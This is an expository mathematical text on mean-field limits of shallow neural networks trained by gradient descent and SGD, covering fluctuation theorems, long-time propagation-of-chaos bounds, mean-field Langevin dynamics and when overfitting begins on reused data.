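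Chen, Rotskoff and colleagues studied this second situation in *A Dynamical Central Limit Theorem for Shallow Neural Networks* (2020). Their networks follow exact gradients of the loss on a fixed training set, so no sampling noise enters during training. In the linear example, exact gradients of the population loss leave only the variance $v\,e^{-2\alpha t}$, which shrinks as training removes the initial error. With SGD, sampling adds variance that approaches $\alpha s^2/(2B)$. The two theorems describe different algorithms, so a bound on the fluctuations of gradient descent does not automatically carry over to SGD.

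Gess, Gvalani and Konarovskyi include the noise in the equation for the distribution. Their stochastic partial differential equation describes a random path at finite step size, whereas the central limit theorem adds a Gaussian correction to a deterministic path. In the linear example, their equation shifts the cloud of neurons by a random amount $m_t$. With effective step size $\alpha/N$ and one training example per step, the deviation of $m_t$ from its limit, multiplied by $\sqrt N$, satisfies the same equation as $h_t$. The noise in their equation represents only the randomness of the training examples, so the equation reproduces the variance from initialization only if it starts from the network's actual initial parameters.

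The two descriptions agree exactly for the mean weight but not for $m_t^2$. When the limiting mean is zero, the Gaussian correction to its square is also zero, although the square of a random mean is positive on average. The stochastic equation does not linearize, so it retains this positive average, which is of order $1/N$.

It also always produces a genuine distribution of neurons, whereas $\bar\mu_t+\eta_t/\sqrt N$ can have negative mass in some regions. For example, if 100 neurons have parameters drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the interval is divided into 100 equal bins, the limit puts a mass of 0.01 in each bin, and the Gaussian correction has a standard deviation of almost 0.01. The corrected mass is then negative in about one bin out of six.

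## Does the approximation survive long training and reused data?

In the linear example, where each neuron computes $wx$, the variance of the mean weight stays below a fixed multiple of $1/N$ at all times, so a wide network of this kind remains close to its limit however long it trains. The general error bounds are much looser because they contain the factor $e^{KT}$ from Grönwall's inequality, which soon cancels the benefit of a large width.

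### The logarithmic barrier

Suppose the error up to time $T$ is at most $e^{KT}/\sqrt N$. This guarantees an error below $\delta$ only for

$$T\le\frac1K\log\big(\delta\sqrt N\big).$$

With $K=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, the guarantee lasts until $T=2.3$ for 10,000 neurons and until $T=6.9$ for 100 million. Each additional unit of training time multiplies the required width by $e^2\approx7.4$. If SGD also trains the output weights, the exponent contains $T^3$, so the guaranteed time grows only like the cube root of $\log N$.

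Many tasks need more time than that. *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (Glasgow, Wu and Bruna, 2025) gives the example of tasks in which the label depends on a single hidden direction of the input. The training time for these tasks can grow like a power of the input dimension $d$, which makes $e^{KT}$ exponentially large in a power of $d$.

The exponential growth can be real. Take again the two-peak example, in which every neuron outputs $h(w)$ and $h$ has peaks of height 0.2 and 1. Let the valley between them have height 0 and curvature 1, set $\alpha=1$, and start every neuron exactly at the bottom. The slope there is zero, so in the limit nothing ever moves and the prediction stays at 0. Now add noise of size $1/N$ to every neuron at every step, which is too weak to appear in the limit equation. A neuron slightly off the bottom moves away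 at a speed proportional to its distance, so the variance of the positions grows like

$$\frac{e^{2t}-1}{2N}.$$

With 10,000 neurons, the standard deviation is about 0.05 at $t=2$ and reaches order 1 around $t=5$. About half of the neurons then climb each peak, and the prediction settles near 0.6.

The order of the limits matters in this example. If $N$ goes to infinity before $t$, the prediction is 0 at every time. If the width $N$ is fixed, the prediction rises to about 0.6 after a time of order $\log N$. A theorem about the late-time behavior of the infinitely wide network therefore need not describe any finite network that has trained for a long time.

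The dynamical central limit theorem of Chen, Rotskoff and colleagues bounds the time-averaged fluctuations at late times, provided the loss decays like $t^{-4}$. But as Glasgow and Bruna (2026) point out in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, the theorem takes $N$ to infinity first, so all terms beyond the linear ones drop out before they have time to grow.

### Where the limit itself ends up

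Long training is most interesting if the limit reaches a good solution. Chizat and Bach proved that, under two main conditions, if the limit flow converges, it converges to a global minimizer.

Their first condition is homogeneity, which means that scaling some of a neuron's parameters by a factor must scale its output by a power of that factor. In $c\,\sigma(w\cdot x)$, doubling $c$ doubles the output. In $c\max(0,w\cdot x)$, doubling all the parameters multiplies the output by four.

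The second condition, for neurons $c\,\sigma(w\cdot x)$, is that the region covered by the starting distribution separates large negative values of $c$ from large positive ones. This holds, for example, when every neuron starts with $c=0$ and the distribution of $w$ covers its whole space.

To see how the conditions work together, consider the correlation between the current prediction error and the output of a neuron with input weights $w$:

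$$q(w)=\mathbb E_\pi\big[(y-g(x))\,\sigma(w\cdot x)\big].$$

With $\alpha=1$, the output weight $c$ of such a neuron changes at the rate $q(w)$. If the flow came to rest at a point that is not a global minimum, convexity of the loss in the distribution would imply $q(w)\ne0$ for some $w$. There are always neurons near that $w$, because the flow moves neurons continuously and cannot open a hole in the separating region. Their output weights would keep changing, which contradicts the flow being at rest.

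In the two-peak example, the neurons have no output weight, and those that start on the left get stuck at the low peak, where the prediction is 0.2. If each neuron instead computes $c\,h(w)$ with a trainable $c$, training raises $c$ to 5 for the neurons at the low peak, and the loss falls to zero.

The theorem does not prove that the flow converges, and it gives no rate. It extends to finite networks trained with exact gradients in continuous time, where the loss approaches the minimum as width and training time both go to infinity. This is because the limit's loss is close to the minimum at some time $T$, and a wide enough finite network has nearly the same loss at $T$. Training with exact gradients never raises the loss, so it stays low after $T$. If the minimum is a perfect fit, the finite network and the limit predict nearly the same function from then on. The argument does not carry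 over directly to SGD, which can raise the loss.

Bounds on how fast the error falls under the limiting dynamics exist only in special cases. Glasgow and colleagues study targets $f^*(x)=\sigma(w_*\cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ is also the network's activation function. Let $k$ be the information exponent, the lowest degree in the Hermite expansion of $\sigma$. For $k\ge4$, they prove that the root-mean-square error under the limiting dynamics falls to $\delta$ within a time of order $d^{(k-2)/2}\,\delta^{-(k-1)}$, which is $d/\delta^3$ when $k=4$.

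Glasgow and Bruna describe a 2026 result by Chizat, Colombo and colleagues for rectified linear units. Near the minimum, the loss falls like a power of $1/t$, with a larger exponent when the target distribution of neurons is smoother. Glasgow and Bruna also cite lower bounds for learning one-layer networks by gradient descent, which show that the rate cannot be fast for every target.

### Noise that makes the network forget

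An error does not grow exponentially if the dynamics contract. If the error $u$ satisfies $u'\le-ru+\delta$ with $u(0)=0$, then it stays below $\delta/r$ forever. Deliberately adding noise can make the dynamics contract in this way.

In mean-field Langevin dynamics, the noise is strong enough to remain in the limit, and a penalty keeps the parameters from spreading without bound. With the penalty $\frac12\|w\|^2$ and temperature $\tau$, each neuron in the limit follows

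$$dZ_t=-\nabla\Psi(Z_t;\mu_t)\,dt-Z_t\,dt+\sqrt{2\tau}\,dB_t.$$

The flow decreases the free energy, which is the loss plus the average penalty minus $\tau$ times the entropy of the distribution. To show how fast, one compares $\mu_t$ with the distribution $\nu_t$ whose density is proportional to $\exp\big(-(\Psi(w;\mu_t)+\frac12\|w\|^2)/\tau\big)$. A logarithmic Sobolev inequality with constant $\rho$ states that for every distribution $\mu$

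$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\nu_t)\le\frac1{2\rho}\int\Big\|\nabla\log\frac{\mu}{\nu_t}\Big\|^2d\mu,$$

where KL is the relative entropy. The right-hand side controls how quickly the free energy falls, and the left-hand side is at least as large as the remaining excess divided by $\tau$. The excess therefore decays at least as fast as $e^{-2\rho\tau t}$. For $N$ neurons, bounds of this kind typically have the form

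$$\text{excess free energy per neuron}\le A\,e^{-c\rho\tau t}+\frac CN,$$

with constants that do not depend on $t$. The second term is the price of finite width, and it does not grow with time.

However, $\rho$ can be exponentially small. If $|\Psi|\le B$, a standard perturbation argument gives $\rho\tau\ge e^{-2B/\tau}$. For $B=1$, this lower bound is 0.14 at $\tau=1$ but $2\times10^{-9}$ at $\tau=0.1$. Raising the temperature $\tau$ improves the bound, but the added noise spreads out the distribution of neurons and keeps the loss above its minimum.

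The slowness is real, not just an artefact of the inequality. In the two-peak example, a neuron at the low peak has to cross a barrier of height $(1-0.2)\times0.2=0.16$, ignoring the penalty. The typical waiting time is of order $e^{0.16/\tau}$, which is about nine million at $\tau=0.01$. Glasgow and colleagues conclude that the logarithmic Sobolev inequality moves the exponential from the error bound into the running time.

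### How a gap grows and shrinks without noise

To do without noise, one has to look more closely at the gap between a real neuron and its ideal partner from the coupling method. Let $\Delta^i=W^i-\bar W^i$. For exact gradients and $\alpha=1$, expanding the velocity around the ideal positions gives

$$\frac{d\Delta^i}{dt}=D_t(i)\,\Delta^i-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^NH_t(i,j)\,\Delta^j+e_t(i)+\text{quadratic terms},$$

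$$D_t(i)=-\nabla^2\Psi(\bar W^i_t;\bar\mu_t),\qquad H_t(i,j)=\mathbb E_\pi\big[\nabla\sigma_*(\bar W_t^i,x)\,\nabla\sigma_*(\bar W_t^j,x)^\top\big].$$

The source $e_t$, of order $1/\sqrt N$, is the sampling error of the $N$ ideal neurons.

The matrix $D_t(i)$ describes how $\Psi$ curves around neuron $i$. Where $\Psi$ curves downward, $D_t(i)$ amplifies the gap between two nearby neurons.

The sum with $H_t$ describes feedback through the prediction. If the gaps together push the prediction too high, the error changes sign and training pushes the neurons back. On its own, this term can only reduce the total squared gap, whose rate of change is

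$$-\frac2N\,\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\Big(\sum_j\nabla\sigma_*(\bar W^j_t,x)\cdot\Delta^j\Big)^2\Big]\le0.$$

Standard proofs ignore the sign of the feedback and replace both matrices by their largest possible size at all times. This can be very wasteful. For the targets with information exponent $k$, a neuron's alignment $a$ with the hidden direction at first grows roughly like $a'=a^{k-1}$. A small gap $\delta$ in the alignment then satisfies

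$$\delta'=(k-1)\,a^{k-2}\,\delta=(k-1)\frac{a'}a\,\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\delta\propto a^{k-1}.$$

With $k=4$ and $d=100$, a typical neuron starts at $a=0.1$. By the time $a$ reaches 1, the gap has grown by a factor of 1,000. This takes about 50 units of time, and the largest growth rate is 3, so Grönwall's inequality gives a bound of about $e^{150}$ on that factor. The actual growth is far smaller because the neuron moves slowly near the start and spends most of its time there, where the amplification is weak.

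Glasgow and colleagues use this relation between speed and amplification to go beyond logarithmic time. But even if each neuron amplifies its gap only by a power of $d$, it could pass the error on, through the feedback, to a neuron that has yet to escape, which would amplify it again. A long enough chain of such neurons would make the error grow exponentially. To rule this out, the paper assumes that the error passed on is small on average, at most of order $1/T$. It also assumes that the target consists of finitely many neurons arranged symmetrically, and that the landscape pulls nearby neurons towards them.

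Under these assumptions, the $\mathcal W_1$ distance from the limit is at most a polynomial in $d$ and $t$, divided by the square root of the smaller of the width $N$ and the number $n$ of training examples. They verify the assumptions for the single-direction targets and obtain the explicit requirement $n\ge d^{11k}$ and $N\ge d^{13k}$. These bounds are polynomial in $d$, but for $k=4$ and $d=10$ they require $10^{44}$ examples and $10^{52}$ neurons.

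### A bound for all time

The polynomial still grows with $t$. In November 2026, Glasgow and Bruna removed the growth for problems in which the limit converges fast enough. Let $f^*(x)=\mathbb E[y\mid x]$ be the best possible prediction, and let

$$\mathcal E_t=\mathbb E\big[(g_t(x)-f^*(x))^2\big]$$

be the limit's excess loss. The matrix $D_t(i)$ is an average of the prediction error times the second derivative of the neuron's output. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its size is at most $C\sqrt{\mathcal E_t}$ for a smoothness constant $C\ge1$. Once the limit fits the target well, there is little left to amplify a gap.

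Over the whole of training, the total amplification is at most

$$e^{CS},\qquad S=\int_0^\infty\sqrt{\mathcal E_t}\,dt.$$

This replaces the factor $e^{KT}$, and it is finite if $\mathcal E_t$ decays like $t^{-c}$ with $c>2$.

The source keeps adding to the gap, however, so this argument alone gives a bound proportional to $t/\sqrt N$. To remove the $t$, Glasgow and Bruna examine the source itself. The $N$ ideal neurons predict slightly wrongly because they are a random sample, and the real neurons move to correct the mistake. In the linear example, this is what happens when the starting weights average 0.1 instead of 0. Late in training the source is nearly constant. In a direction where the feedback has strength $\lambda$, the gap $x$ then follows

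$$x'=-\lambda x+e,\qquad|e|\le\sqrt\lambda\,\epsilon,$$

with $\epsilon$ of order $1/\sqrt N$. It can approach $\epsilon/\sqrt\lambda$, which is large if $\lambda$ is small. For $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\lambda=0.0001$, real and ideal neurons can end up a distance of 1 apart. But the squared effect on the prediction is $\lambda x^2\le\epsilon^2=0.0001$. The neurons may wander far in directions that hardly affect the output. Glasgow and Bruna therefore bound the gap between the predictions and leave open whether the neurons themselves stay close.

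The quadratic terms limit this calculation to times up to about $(N/d)^{1/6}$. At that time, the limit's excess loss is about $(d/N)^{c/6}$, and the finite network's is not much larger. Exact gradients never raise the loss, so both predictions stay close to $f^*$ from then on, and hence to each other.

Their formal corollary covers exact gradients of the population loss. Suppose $\mathcal E_t\le1$ during a burn-in period of length $B\ge1$ and $\mathcal E_t\le(t+1-B)^{-c}$ afterwards, with $c>2$. Then, with high probability and up to logarithms and a factor that depends on $C$,

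$$\sup_{t\ge0}\mathbb E_x\big[(g^N_t(x)-g_t(x))^2\big]\le\Big(\frac{e^{20C(B+c/(c-2))}\,d}N\Big)^{\min(c,6)/6},$$

where $g^N_t$ is the prediction of the network with $N$ neurons. (The informal theorem in their introduction has $d^{1/3}/N$ for the general case, but the proof gives $(d/N)^{1/3}$.)

| Decay of the excess loss | Squared gap in the predictions | Extra width for a gap 100 times smaller |
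|---|---|---|
| just faster than $t^{-2}$ | about $N^{-1/3}$ | 1,000,000 times |
| $t^{-3}$ | $N^{-1/2}$ | 10,000 times |
| $t^{-4}$ | $N^{-2/3}$ | 1,000 times |
| $t^{-6}$ or faster | $N^{-1}$ | 100 times |

The constants are still enormous. Even with $C=B=1$ and $c=6$, the exponential is $e^{50}$, about $5\times10^{21}$, and it grows exponentially with the burn-in time. If $B$ is of order $\log d$, the bound is still polynomial in $d$, but it becomes exponential if the burn-in lasts a power of $d$, as it does for the single-direction targets with $k\ge4$. If the bound on their training time is sharp, the excess loss for these targets also decays too slowly, like $t^{-2/3}$ for $k=4$. The 2025 and 2026 theorems therefore cover different problems.

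The decay condition also forces the limit to fit $f^*$ perfectly, so the theorem excludes flows that converge to an imperfect fit. In the two-peak example with half of the neurons on each side, the prediction settles at 0.6 and $S$ is infinite. A finite network still stays within order $1/\sqrt N$ of the limit in this example, because its only lasting error is in the share of neurons on each side. So fast convergence to a perfect fit is sufficient for a bound at all times, but not necessary.

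### How fast does the loss fall in practice?

Glasgow and Bruna tested the decay condition by training networks of 32,768 rectified linear units on 1,024 examples, with step size 0.1, up to time 512. The targets depended on one input coordinate and had four degrees of smoothness, $\gamma=1,2,4,8$. They tracked the integral of $\sqrt{\mathcal E_t}$ to see whether it levelled off.

With two inputs, the integral kept growing for $\gamma=1$ and levelled off for the smoother targets. This agrees with the local rate $t^{-(\gamma+1)}$ that Chizat, Colombo and colleagues proved for a variant of the problem. At $\gamma=1$ the rate is $t^{-2}$, and the integral diverges logarithmically. With 128 inputs, the integral levelled off for all four targets, at higher values for the rougher ones.

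These experiments support the theorem's assumption but do not test its conclusion, because they do not compare the gap at different widths. They also used trained output weights and an activation with a kink, both of which the formal theorem excludes. Part of the fast decay may come from fitting the particular 1,024 examples, which are few for 128 inputs, although Glasgow and Bruna report that doubling the number of examples hardly changed the results.

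### Training on the same examples again

So far every example was new. Suppose instead that there are $n$ fixed training examples and each SGD step picks one of them at random, with replacement. Given the dataset, the picks are independent draws from the empirical data distribution

$$\hat\pi_n=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\delta_{(x_i,y_i)}.$$

This is one-pass SGD with $\hat\pi_n$ as the true distribution. The law of large numbers therefore applies without a new proof, and $\hat\pi_n$ replaces $\pi$ in the limit equation. The limit path now descends the training loss. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos had to reuse images to train their widest MNIST networks, so those networks belong to this setting.

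In practice, people usually shuffle the dataset and go through it in order. The samples are then dependent, but for a dataset of fixed size $n$ the limit should be the same as with independent sampling. A full pass takes only $n/N$ units of training time, during which the network changes very little, so the steps of the pass add up to almost exactly $n$ gradient steps on the training loss.

SGD stays close to the limit path for the training loss if the network is wide. That path stays close to the limit path for the population loss if there are many training examples, and widening the network does not shrink the gap between the two paths. Their velocities differ by order $\sqrt{d/n}$, so Grönwall's inequality bounds this gap by order $e^{KT}\sqrt{d/n}$ up to a fixed time $T$.

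The linear example with $d$ inputs shows what can happen later. The mean weight vector converges to the true one when trained on the population loss, but to the least-squares solution when trained on the training loss with $n>d$. For Gaussian inputs, the expected excess loss of the least-squares solution is $ds^2/(n-d-1)$, which does not depend on the width. With 784 inputs and $s=1$, this is 0.008 for 100,000 examples and 3.6 for 1,000.

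The theorem of Glasgow and Bruna also covers gradient descent on a fixed training set, as long as every step uses all $n$ examples and the population path again converges fast enough. The bound on the squared gap between the trained network and this path then has two additional terms, one of order $(d/n)^{1/4}$, up to logarithms, and one of order $\sqrt\eta$ for step size $\eta$. This bound holds for all time. Halving the first term takes 16 times as many examples. In the linear example the final excess is proportional to $d/n$, so the exponent $\frac14$ is probably far from the best possible.

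A bound on overfitting can hold for all training times, even when the network has far more parameters than examples, because the output weights are fixed. The prediction is then an average over neurons, and an average cannot correlate with the label noise more strongly than the most correlated single neuron does. That neuron's correlation is at most of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, however many neurons there are.

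### When overfitting begins

Trained output weights remove this protection, but they need time to grow. If their average size is $A$, the correlation with the noise can reach order $A\sqrt{d/n}$. Let $r=n/(Nd)$ be the number of examples per input weight. To fit noise of standard deviation $s$, the output weights must reach a size of order

$$s\sqrt{n/d}=s\sqrt{rN}.$$

In a mean-field network they start at order 1.

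Montanari and Urbani (2025) calculate how long this takes in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*. Their labels are a function of one direction of a Gaussian input, plus noise, and they train the network with exact gradients of the training loss. They let $n$ and $d$ go to infinity in proportion, then consider large widths at fixed $r$. Their method, dynamical mean-field theory, comes from the physics of disordered systems and tracks correlations between different times in training. They apply it to a Gaussian approximation of the network and solve the resulting equations partly numerically, so the main predictions are not theorems.

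They find three stages for networks that start with output weights of order 1:

- At times of order 1, the network learns the hidden direction. Training and test error fall together, as in the mean-field limit, and in favourable cases reach the level of the label noise.
- Between order 1 and order $N$, the training error falls slowly and the test error hardly changes.
- At times of order $N$, the output weights approach size $\sqrt N$. The training error goes to zero while the test error rises.

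The onset occurs at times of order $N$ because, at finite width, the output weights contain a correction to the mean-field limit that grows like $t/N$. This correction is negligible at any fixed time and becomes important when $t$ is comparable to $N$.

During the last stage, the learned overlap between the neurons and the hidden direction also shrinks to order $1/\sqrt N$, and the test error rises to that of a kernel method. Output weights of size $\sqrt N$ turn the factor $1/N$ into $1/\sqrt N$, so long training moves the network from mean-field scaling to the output scale of the fixed-kernel regime.

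Here too, the limits $N \to \infty$ and $t \to \infty$ do not commute. Training and test error agree at every time if $N$ goes to infinity first, but the network fits the noise if $t$ does. At fixed $r$, wider networks begin to overfit later, although they have more parameters. But this comparison also gives them proportionally more examples, so it does not show what happens when one widens a network on a fixed dataset.

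Montanari and Urbani compared their predictions with SGD on actual networks with 200 inputs, $r=0.3$ and noise of standard deviation 0.3, and found good agreement. They also prove two weaker statements. First, the output weights grow at most linearly in time, which keeps the gap between test and training error below a constant times $(1+t)^2/\sqrt N$, so overfitting cannot begin before a time of order $N^{1/4}$. Second, the network follows the mean-field limit up to a time of order $(\log N)^{1/3}$, where the cube root again comes from training the output weights. Without constants, the three times compare as follows.

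| | $N=10^4$ | $N=10^8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Proved: network follows the mean-field limit, $(\log N)^{1/3}$ | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Proved: no overfitting yet, $N^{1/4}$ | 10 | 100 |
| Predicted: overfitting begins, $N$ | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |

SGD needs many passes through the data to reach a time of order $N$. It follows the exact gradients only if its effective step size is much smaller than $1/d$, so it needs far more than $Nd$ steps. With $n=rNd$ examples, that is far more than $1/r$ passes.

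Larger steps introduce minibatch noise, which exact gradients leave out. Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory*, include this noise by replacing SGD with a continuous-time process that has one Brownian motion for each training example. They prove that the distribution of the parameters converges to the solution of a closed set of equations as $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion. In high dimensions, the process only approximates SGD, most accurately when the ratio of learning rate to batch size is small. Their theorem keeps the width fixed, so it leaves open how batch noise shifts the onset of overfitting in very wide networks.
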